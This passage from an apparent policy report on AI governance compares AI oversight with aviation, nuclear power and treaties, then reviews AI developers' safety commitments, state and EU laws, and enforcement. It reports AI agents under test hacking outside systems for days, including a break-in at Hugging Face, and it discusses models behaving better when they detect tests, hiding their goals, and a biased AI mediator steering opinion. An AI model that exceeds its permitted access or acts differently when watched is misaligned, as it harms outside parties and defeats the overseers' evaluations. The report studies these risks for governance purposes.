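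Othman and Sandholm showed that in some markets of this kind, a trader with full information and no stake in the outcome can also profit by getting a worse option chosen (cited in *Carroll Mechanisms*, 2026).

For example, suppose law A trades at 58 and law B at 30, and the government will pass whichever has the higher price. A well-informed trader knows that A is really worth 60 and B 50. The trader would earn very little by correcting the price of A. If the trader instead buys B until its price reaches 59, and the price rises steadily, the trader pays an average of 44.5 for something worth 50. The government passes B, the trader makes a profit, and the public gets the worse law. Other well-informed traders might push the price of B back down, but a market on an obscure technical rule may not have any.

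### Making the markets more reliable

The simplest fix is for ministers to publish what they know before trading ends, so that traders learn nothing new from the decision. This would work for an ordinary budget question, but governments will often refuse to publish intelligence about a rival's AI or a dangerous flaw in a model.

A more general fix is to leave part of the decision to chance. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the option with the best forecast can give traders a reason to be dishonest, and that a partly random rule can remove that reason. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies this idea to markets where traders bet on many studies but researchers can repeat only a few. If prices determine which studies researchers repeat, traders may distort prices so that the studies they have bet the most on are chosen. The paper proposes picking studies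 partly at random and dividing each payout by the study's chance of being picked.

In the example of the two laws, the government might pass the higher-priced law 95% of the time and the lower-priced one 5%. A bet on the lower-priced law would then count only one time in 20 but pay 20 times as much. On average, the trader earns as much by correcting B's price as if the bet always counted, and loses money by pushing the price above 50.

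Random choice can also solve the problem of the ministers' secret intelligence. If bets count only when a lottery decides whether the law passes, traders can't learn anything about the ministers' fears from the result.

The drawback is that the government must follow the lottery even when it believes the result is the worse option. That may be acceptable when choosing which studies to repeat, but it is hard to imagine a president rejecting a treaty on superintelligence because of a lottery. The method suits small, frequent decisions much better, such as which data centres to inspect first. But a government that makes many small decisions at random can measure the results directly, as the American safety agency could with its lottery, and may not need a market.

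Some attacks on futarchy require human judgement to stop. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways to manipulate markets that decide what to do with a digital asset, by pushing up the price of a proposal's success without making the asset more valuable. Its remedies rely on people who review proposals before the market opens. A government that used futarchy would have to appoint such reviewers and keep them independent, which is much the same problem Gujarat had with its auditors.

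### AI that helps people agree

Even with a good market, people still have to decide what they want from a policy. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether AI could help with this. Its system is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a political question, and the AI drafts statements that it predicts the group will support. The members rank the drafts and criticise the top-ranked one, and the AI then revises it.

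More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The system used a language model from 2022, so current models could probably write better drafts.

These results are promising for a citizens' assembly on AI that must turn a hundred opinions into a recommendation. But the experiments measured agreement and preferences, not whether groups decided well, and people can agree on a bad policy. Researchers could test the quality of decisions by giving groups problems with known answers, such as past policies whose results most people haven't heard of, and randomly assigning each group an AI or a human mediator.

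Trials of AI mediators should also test whether a biased mediator can shift a group's views without anyone noticing. An AI developer could supply the system that drafts a statement of the public's view on how to regulate AI, and a slight bias towards voluntary rules would be hard to spot in a well-written compromise.

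## Safety records of aviation, nuclear power and other regulated industries

Some industries have accident records going back half a century or more, whereas randomised trials last a few years. These records can show whether oversight keeps working after public attention fades and companies start cutting costs. But it is hard to tell from them what caused accident rates to change, because technology, experience, wealth and liability law all changed over the same decades.

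Commercial aviation is the most commonly cited success story. A passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to figures from MIT professor Arnold Barnett in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (MIT News). *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that regulation contributed to a more than 1,000-fold improvement in aviation safety. It probably did, but so did better engines, flight simulators and collision warnings. Barnett credits technology, training and regulators without trying to separate their effects. The risk fell by about 7% a year for decades, which doesn't look like the effect of any one reform. However, a regulator that corrects many small faults would also produce a steady fall.

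The effect of liability on safety is hard to predict. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that small aircraft had fewer accidents after a 1994 US law ended manufacturers' liability for older planes, apparently because owners and pilots took more care.

Thalidomide allows an unusually clean comparison of countries that had the same technology at the same time but different oversight. Companies sold this sedative in dozens of countries from 1957, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better safety data and never approved it. American doctors had only trial samples, and the agency knows of 17 affected children. The drug and the science were the same everywhere, so the regulator was almost certainly the reason that the United States had so few cases.

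Comparisons between airlines are harder to interpret. Barnett found 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding in the least safe group of countries as in the safest. Better aircraft can't explain the whole difference, because the same manufacturers sell aircraft all over the world. But the less safe countries also tend to be poorer, with worse runways and fewer experienced staff. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025 for airlines on its safety audit register and 2.55 for the rest. The audit may help, but well-run airlines are also more likely to seek it and pass.

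### How aviation learns from its failures

A regulator, in the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has to certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers. After a crash, a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, looks for the cause. The board can't write rules or impose fines, so it has no decisions of its own to defend and can freely criticise the FAA. An international convention requires other countries to investigate accidents too, but the International Air Transport Association finds that governments completed only 63% of reports on accidents in 2019–23 as required, and 19% in Africa.

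Investigators learn only from accidents that have already happened. In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing everyone on board, because its crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

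The FAA responded by paying NASA to collect confidential reports, because pilots would hesitate to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. Two analysts read each report within five working days and may phone the reporter for details. If they find a hazard, they alert whoever can fix it. They then remove the names and destroy the original report.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA waives the penalty for breaking a rule if the person reports the breach within ten days. The breach must also have been unintentional, involved no crime or accident, and been the person's first in five years.

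NASA has received over 2.3 million aviation safety reports and issued about 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. Many of the fixes are small. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. NASA admits that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The number of reports doesn't measure danger either, since it rose from about 400 a month to over 10,000 while flying became safer.

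### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had delegated most of the certification work to Boeing employees, a long-standing practice that makes up for the agency's shortage of staff and expertise.

Boeing had fitted larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled, and added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down in certain conditions. At first, MCAS could move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The new version relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, and could activate again after the pilots corrected it.

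Some FAA staff knew about the change to MCAS, but Boeing didn't tell the officials who decided what pilots needed to learn. Those officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines about $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly triggered MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down, and the crew lost control. The FAA reminded pilots how to handle such a fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same kind of failure. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA followed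 two days later.

A US House committee later publicised a 2016 survey of Boeing staff who did work on the FAA's behalf. Of those who responded, 39% said they had felt undue pressure. Like Gujarat's pollution auditors, these staff depended on the company they were checking. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in who does delegated work and required manufacturers to disclose systems such as MCAS. Yet in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX because workers had not put back four bolts. In 2025 the safety board mainly blamed Boeing but also criticised the FAA's inspections.

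Delegation can work, since the FAA had relied on it for decades while flying became safer. It failed here largely because Boeing changed the system after the early assessments and the people who needed to know didn't find out. An evaluator who approves an AI model would likewise need to hear about any later change that lets the model do more without a person's approval.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

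The American nuclear industry also ignored a near miss. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but recovered in time. In March 1979 operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, made the same mistake, and about half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and there were no known deaths.

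The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not put overall safety first. If several plants shared a problem, the NRC could label it "generic" and license each plant without solving it.

Later that year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes these inspections. About every two years, 15 to 20 people, including staff from other utilities, visit each plant. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies and compare the plant with standards that are often stricter than the law. They rate the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 and privately tell the utility's chief executive the rating.

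If a utility ignores the findings, INPO can go to its board and, as a last resort, suspend its membership. As of 2007, INPO had never had to suspend a member. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the threat is serious because the industry's mutual insurer, NEIL, covers only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections when setting premiums. INPO can also turn to the regulator, the NRC, and once leaked damaging information to it to get a plant owner's top executives fired.

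US nuclear plants' performance improved greatly. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Radiation doses and industrial accident rates had fallen sevenfold. According to INPO's latest account, included in NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), performance was still near record levels at the end of 2024. But emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, and the industry is struggling to meet its goal of halving serious failures from their 2021 level.

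INPO was only partly responsible for the improvement. The industry's lobby group, NEI, also credits the utilities, the NRC and rules that focus on the largest risks in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020). The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and the sale of plants to companies that ran several of them raised output by about 10%. The watchdog group POGO disputes that the NRC improved, and in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* accuses it of letting serious problems go unfixed for nearly twenty years after the accident.

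High output doesn't show that a reactor is safe. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten nearly through the reactor's thick steel lid. The NRC had let the plant delay an inspection by several weeks, and INPO's regular visits had not prevented the damage. The absence of another US meltdown since 1979 doesn't prove that reactors are safe either. If meltdowns happened once every 15 years on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of going 45 years without one.

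The best evidence for INPO concerns its effect on behaviour. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews, describes INPO as a powerful force for change in an industry whose safety practices had been appalling. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) attributes INPO's success to peer pressure, the utilities' shared public reputation and a constant threat of government action.

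The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly, although it makes sure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is told of any breach of federal rules. Confidentiality makes sense for engineers who want to fix problems, but it means people who live near a plant can't see its rating. A similar system for AI would keep companies' ratings from the public too.

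### Whether people can run dangerous systems safely

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow drew a bleaker lesson from Three Mile Island, arguing that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. At Three Mile Island, for example, a valve stuck open, but its indicator light went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. The systems are also tightly coupled, which means that one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices can add to the danger by giving the system more parts that interact.

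Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, which seemed to avoid such accidents. The staff trained constantly, checked each other's work and treated small errors as warnings. In an emergency, whoever knew most took charge, and even a junior sailor on a carrier's deck could stop a landing.

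The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against near-accidents with American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and someone drove onto the runway to stop them. Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better, partly because the military often played down its mistakes.

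Both theories are hard to refute, since Perrow's supporters can count any disaster as evidence and the Berkeley group chose organisations that were already succeeding. Aviation counts against the strong form of Perrow's theory, because airliners became much safer as they became more complex. The MAX crashes give the theory little support, since engineers could have foreseen that a single sensor would fail.

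Whether an AI system is tightly coupled depends largely on how people use it. A chatbot that answers questions isn't, because someone can read the answer before acting on it. Thousands of AI agents changing software together could be, and then nobody may have time to do what the sailor on the carrier does. Limiting how fast agents can act might therefore help more than better training for the people watching them.

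### Why one treaty worked better than another

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful environmental treaty. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. The treaty first required countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments phased them out. Every country joined, and production of ozone-depleting chemicals has fallen by about 99%.

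Several things made it easier to phase out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. An American government analysis found that cutting CFCs would be worth it for the United States even if no other country did. Members of the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and gave poorer countries money and extra time. Cheating could also be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that one banned gas was declining more slowly than it should have been. Others traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

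Nuclear safeguards face a harder problem, because a country may believe its survival depends on cheating. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their nuclear material. For years it mostly inspected what governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The agency then gained wider powers in countries that agreed to them.

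North Korea exposed a different weakness, in enforcement. Inspectors found in 1992 that its account of its plutonium was inconsistent, but it refused further access, expelled them ten years later, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the problem, but other governments couldn't agree on a response strong enough to stop it. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them within about a decade. The treaty is only part of the reason, because alliances and the cost of a bomb also held the number down.

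In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under international control, but the plan failed completely. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them argues that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that the 1968 treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. This supports Friedman's point that Beijing would distrust an AI deal that preserved the American lead.

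Incentives could help persuade countries to join an international AI standards body. Ho and colleagues, who use civil aviation as one of their models for such a body, list getting countries to take part among the main obstacles. In aviation, the FAA checks whether foreign governments supervise their airlines properly and blocks new routes to the United States for airlines from countries that fail. Countries that make AI chips could similarly restrict sales to places with poor oversight, though this would have little effect on a country that makes its own chips.

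### How closely AI resembles these industries

| | Commercial aviation | US nuclear power | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Designs fly for decades | Reactors run for decades | New models arrive within months |
| Measure of danger | Accidents and deaths per flight | Shutdowns, radiation doses, peer ratings | No agreed measure |
| Small failures to learn from | Over 100,000 US reports a year | Frequent minor faults | Many, but perhaps not of the most dangerous kind |
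| Number of companies | Hundreds of airlines, few manufacturers | 22 INPO members | A handful of leading developers |
| Ease of hiding work | Hard | Hard | Large data centres are visible, but their calculations aren't |

AI changes much faster than nuclear power, which is a serious difference but doesn't rule out inspection. A visit every two years would miss several generations of AI models. Since 2014, however, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has also monitored plants' data between visits and stepped in when it has seen signs of decline. Evaluators inside AI companies could do the same.

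The lack of an agreed measure is worse, because without one nobody can tell whether a safety rule is working. Ratings like INPO's, which rely on expert judgement as well as accident counts, might be a partial answer. A count of reported incidents would be a bad substitute. As in aviation, more reports might mean only that people had become more honest, and a developer that reported its failures would look worse than one that hid them.

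Small AI failures are common. The OpenAI agents that attacked unrelated computer systems in 2026 did little damage, and a confidential reporting system could let rival developers learn from such a case before it happened to them. But an AI model, unlike an aircraft, may behave better when it detects a test. A misaligned model could therefore have an excellent record until it was capable enough to do serious harm.

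Most nuclear utilities were local monopolies in 1979, so they lost little by showing each other their plants. In 2025, the industry planned to lend the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) about 650 people for short assignments. AI developers are few enough to inspect each other, but a developer that let in a rival's engineers could give away the methods it depends on. Independent inspectors would solve this problem, though they might have less recent experience of the work.

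Banned work is also easier to hide in AI. Governments could track chips, as "AI 2040: Plan A" proposes, but they can't detect a banned training run by sampling the air, as they can with a banned gas.

### The case for borrowing from these industries, and against it

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes the most developed case for applying the nuclear power industry's approach to AI. It argues that AI developers share a reputation, as nuclear utilities did, so one company's disaster could bring a public backlash against them all. It therefore proposes that governments require developers to buy insurance, preferably from a mutual that they own, which would inspect its members and make them follow safety rules. The law would protect this cooperation from antitrust suits. The paper says the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry body, has "a very long way to go" before it resembles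 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The history of nuclear power also gives a reason to doubt this plan. Utilities had liability insurance before Three Mile Island, and from 1975 they had to help pay for each other's major accidents, but they didn't start policing each other until after Three Mile Island. The paper puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at $20 billion, so insurers would have little financial reason to care whether a catastrophe cost $50 billion or $5 trillion. Insurers might still prevent smaller disasters with the same causes.

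Confidential reporting is easier to copy. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to improve incident reporting under the EU's AI Act by separating reports from liability and creating independent investigators. These changes wouldn't require governments to agree on how dangerous AI is. But a company that could escape paying victims by reporting an accident would have less reason to prevent it. The American aviation system avoids this problem by waiving penalties only for minor, accidental breaches, and AI laws could do the same.

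The strongest argument against relying on these precedents is that most of the reforms came after a disaster. Pilots got a confidential reporting system after the TWA crash, utilities began inspecting each other after a meltdown, and Congress tightened certification after 346 people had died. *Beyond Training* notes that aviation accepts some failures and invests heavily in learning from each, which doesn't work for irreversible failures. People also study the industries that survived their early accidents, which may make learning from disaster look more reliable than it is.

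Hatz responds to critics of the nuclear comparison that differences between the industries can be useful too, because they can show why a policy would fail for AI. The works in her review also include a rule requiring developers to show in advance that certain risks are below a set limit. Thalidomide suggests that such a rule can work, since the United States avoided most of the harm by demanding evidence first. But Kelsey could ask for trials of a drug that stayed the same, and nuclear engineers can estimate how often pumps and valves fail, whereas nobody can yet calculate the chance that a capable AI system is hiding its goals. A regulator might therefore have to either refuse every such system or apply the rule loosely and trust the developer's own estimate, much as the FAA trusted Boeing's.

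## How AI developers have behaved under rules and outside scrutiny

AI developers have made public promises about safety since 2023, and binding rules have applied to some of them since 2025. This record is much shorter than aviation's, but it covers the companies that a regulator of advanced AI would oversee.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft, and Apple joined in 2024. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them, so Wang, Huang and colleagues checked in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, giving a point when the company's own public documents, up to the end of 2024,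 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about three quarters of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Every company had reported what its model could do, which also helps to market the model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their model weights. The highest category average was 92%, for labelling AI-made images and sound, but half of the companies didn't make models that produce these and mostly got the points automatically.

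These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guards its model weights well but doesn't disclose how gets no points, even though secrecy may help protect them. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse.

The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, since companies may have promised what they already planned to do. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum may have helped its members, or more careful companies may have been more likely to join, as with the airlines on the safety audit register.

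### Grades for safety frameworks

Many developers have published a frontier safety framework, a set of rules on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

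Those scores depend on the researchers' own idea of a good framework, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their comparison between companies is more informative. The typical developer could triple its score, to 54%, by copying the best existing practice on every criterion.

The frameworks are vaguest where a company would have to give something up. None of the 12 scored as high as 25% for defining how much risk the company will accept, and seven scored zero on internal audits. Many companies write that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, often without making clear who would decide. Several also judge risk relative to their competitors. If each company may release any model that is no more dangerous than those already on the market, one careless release allows the others to release equally dangerous models without breaking a rule.

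The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is newer and covers more than frameworks. The institute collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies by letter in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows five of the nine companies, alongside their scores from Wang and colleagues.

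| Company | White House promises with public evidence, 2024 | Safety framework, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 | Overall, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | B- | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google (DeepMind in 2026) | 77% | C | D | C |
| Meta | 67% | C- | F | D+ |
| xAI | Didn't sign | D | F | F |

No company scored above a D+ on "existential safety", which means readiness for extreme risks from future systems. The institute had to assume that companies' official reports were true. It also campaigns on AI risk, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. That is only one of 37 indicators, though, and Stelling and colleagues also ranked Anthropic first.

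The index's most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. For some, whether they pause now depends on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes how the voluntary system began to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement for it.

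This roughly matches the simple game by Askell and colleagues, in which a company that doubts its rivals will be careful has less reason to be careful itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause, but neither committed to go first. Both made their support conditional on well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can check.

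### The laws in force

Three sets of rules matter most to the leading developers in December 2026, although New York's don't apply until January.

| Law | When it applies | What it requires | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
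| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Almost the same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Tell the European Commission about the most advanced models, assess and reduce their risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to publish the evidence, and the state can check what they say. This should give legislators better information when they write the next law. Regulatory capture is a concern because the pool of experts is small. One of the study's authors has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

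SB 53 lets the state fine a company for violating its own framework but doesn't require the framework to be strict. This gives companies a reason to promise less, for example by saying they "may consider" stopping if a model passes a certain test score instead of committing to stop, because the vaguer wording is hard to violate. The four big developers softened their promises around the time these laws arrived, but competition would explain that just as well.

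New York's law resembles California's because Governor Hochul thought the original bill was too broad and not specific enough. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the legislature copied the framework requirements from SB 53. Companies must describe, for example, their risk thresholds, cybersecurity and use of outside evaluators. New York could still end up stricter than California, because the state's financial regulator will have broad authority to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, described in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

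The European Union has much stronger powers. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, and order companies to correct problems, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

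European fines can also be much larger than California's. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined €900 million in Europe. If releasing a model early is worth $1 billion, as in the earlier example about auditors, a $1 million fine in California takes away a thousandth of the gain.

American federal law has nothing comparable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models, but none has passed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that President Trump's December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard".

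### What enforcement has looked like

The first public accusation under SB 53 shows how hard a company's own framework can be to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. The model had reached the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own framework and change it, as long as it follows it and doesn't lie about it.

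OpenAI may have read its own rule correctly, but a regulator can't do much to enforce a rule if the company that wrote it waits until the model's release to explain what it means.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, didn't cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI agent under test spent days hacking into outside systems, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is probably because the law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. New York's law has the same condition, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A near miss like the one at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 1977 would not have counted either. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, now says the omission was a mistake. Governor Newsom had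 vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

California used its general legal powers against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served the company with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In November he sued, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI is a "public nuisance", a charge that long predates AI (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

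Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that, according to the complaint, the company answered the subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The case is at an early stage, but if the allegations are true, a state with the power to sue has spent months without learning how many such incidents there were. An inspector already inside the company could have found out much sooner.

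The European Commission has started more gently. It gained the power to fine developers on August 2, days after news of the hack, but it calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice", and an official promised Tech Policy Press a "constructive dialogue". A trade group for small technology companies complained that Europe had responded to the hack with silence. Talking first is sensible for a new regulator that still has a lot to learn from the companies. INPO also does much of its work in private, but nuclear utilities know they will face consequences if they ignore it, and the Commission hasn't yet given AI developers much reason to expect the same.

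The fastest intervention used export controls, which aren't about AI safety. In June 2026 Anthropic released its model Fable 5, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, and also limited access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. So a government that is worried enough can stop a release almost immediately. But export controls are designed to restrict who may have a technology, and a regulator would need different powers to find out whether a developer had tested its model properly.

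### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

A company can also try to restrain itself through its board. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2023 a non-profit board still controlled its commercial arm. The directors had a duty to the company's mission of making AGI benefit humanity and no obligation to maximise profits. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

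OpenAI's board had the legal right to fire Sam Altman as chief executive, but he was back in the job within five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Most of the directors who had voted to fire Altman left the board.

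The evidence only partly supports the common description of Sam Altman's dismissal and reinstatement at OpenAI in 2023 as a safety board losing to commercial interests. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the events concluded in 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from worries about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The directors explained very little at the time, and employees might have reacted differently if they had heard a detailed account of the problem.

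The episode shows that a board can't use its power if staff and money can move to a rival within a week. Race models leave this out because they treat each developer as a single player that sticks to its decisions.

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California required it to keep a safety committee that can stop a model's release. But the Future of Life Institute's index still recommends that OpenAI no longer let its leaders overrule a separate internal group that advises on safety.

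### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic tries to solve the problem differently, and its filing to sell shares to the public in October 2026 disclosed the details. According to Fortune's October 2026 article on the company's share structure, a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares. The seven founders, through a company of their own, hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else. They keep those votes even if they give away their other shares, and each has pledged to give away 80% of them. Their control ends once the number of founders in that company has been below three for 90 days.

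Outside investors therefore can't force Anthropic to drop a safety rule. Even if they all voted together, they would have 49.9% of the votes and no say over most of the board. That removes one source of pressure but leaves a few people with a great deal of power, which is Karpf's objection to letting Amodei set the pace.

The harder case is when the founders themselves want to go too fast. The trust could then elect directors who would replace the chief executive. But the trust's powers can be amended, so their strength depends on who has to agree to an amendment and whether the founders could push one through. Anthropic's staff could also threaten to leave for a competitor, which is the threat that defeated OpenAI's board. If the trust ever overruled the founders on an expensive safety question and the decision stood, that would be much better evidence of its strength than any provision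 in the filing.

### When scrutiny changed what developers did

In August 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it would slow the pace of model development while it overhauled its research and training systems (Reuters, *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). No law required this, but the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a strong reason to look careful. Alabama opened an investigation days after the announcement. A California subpoena followed, along with reports of a federal investigation into several developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Such an announcement gives outsiders a claim to check, though it doesn't show how much the company slowed down.

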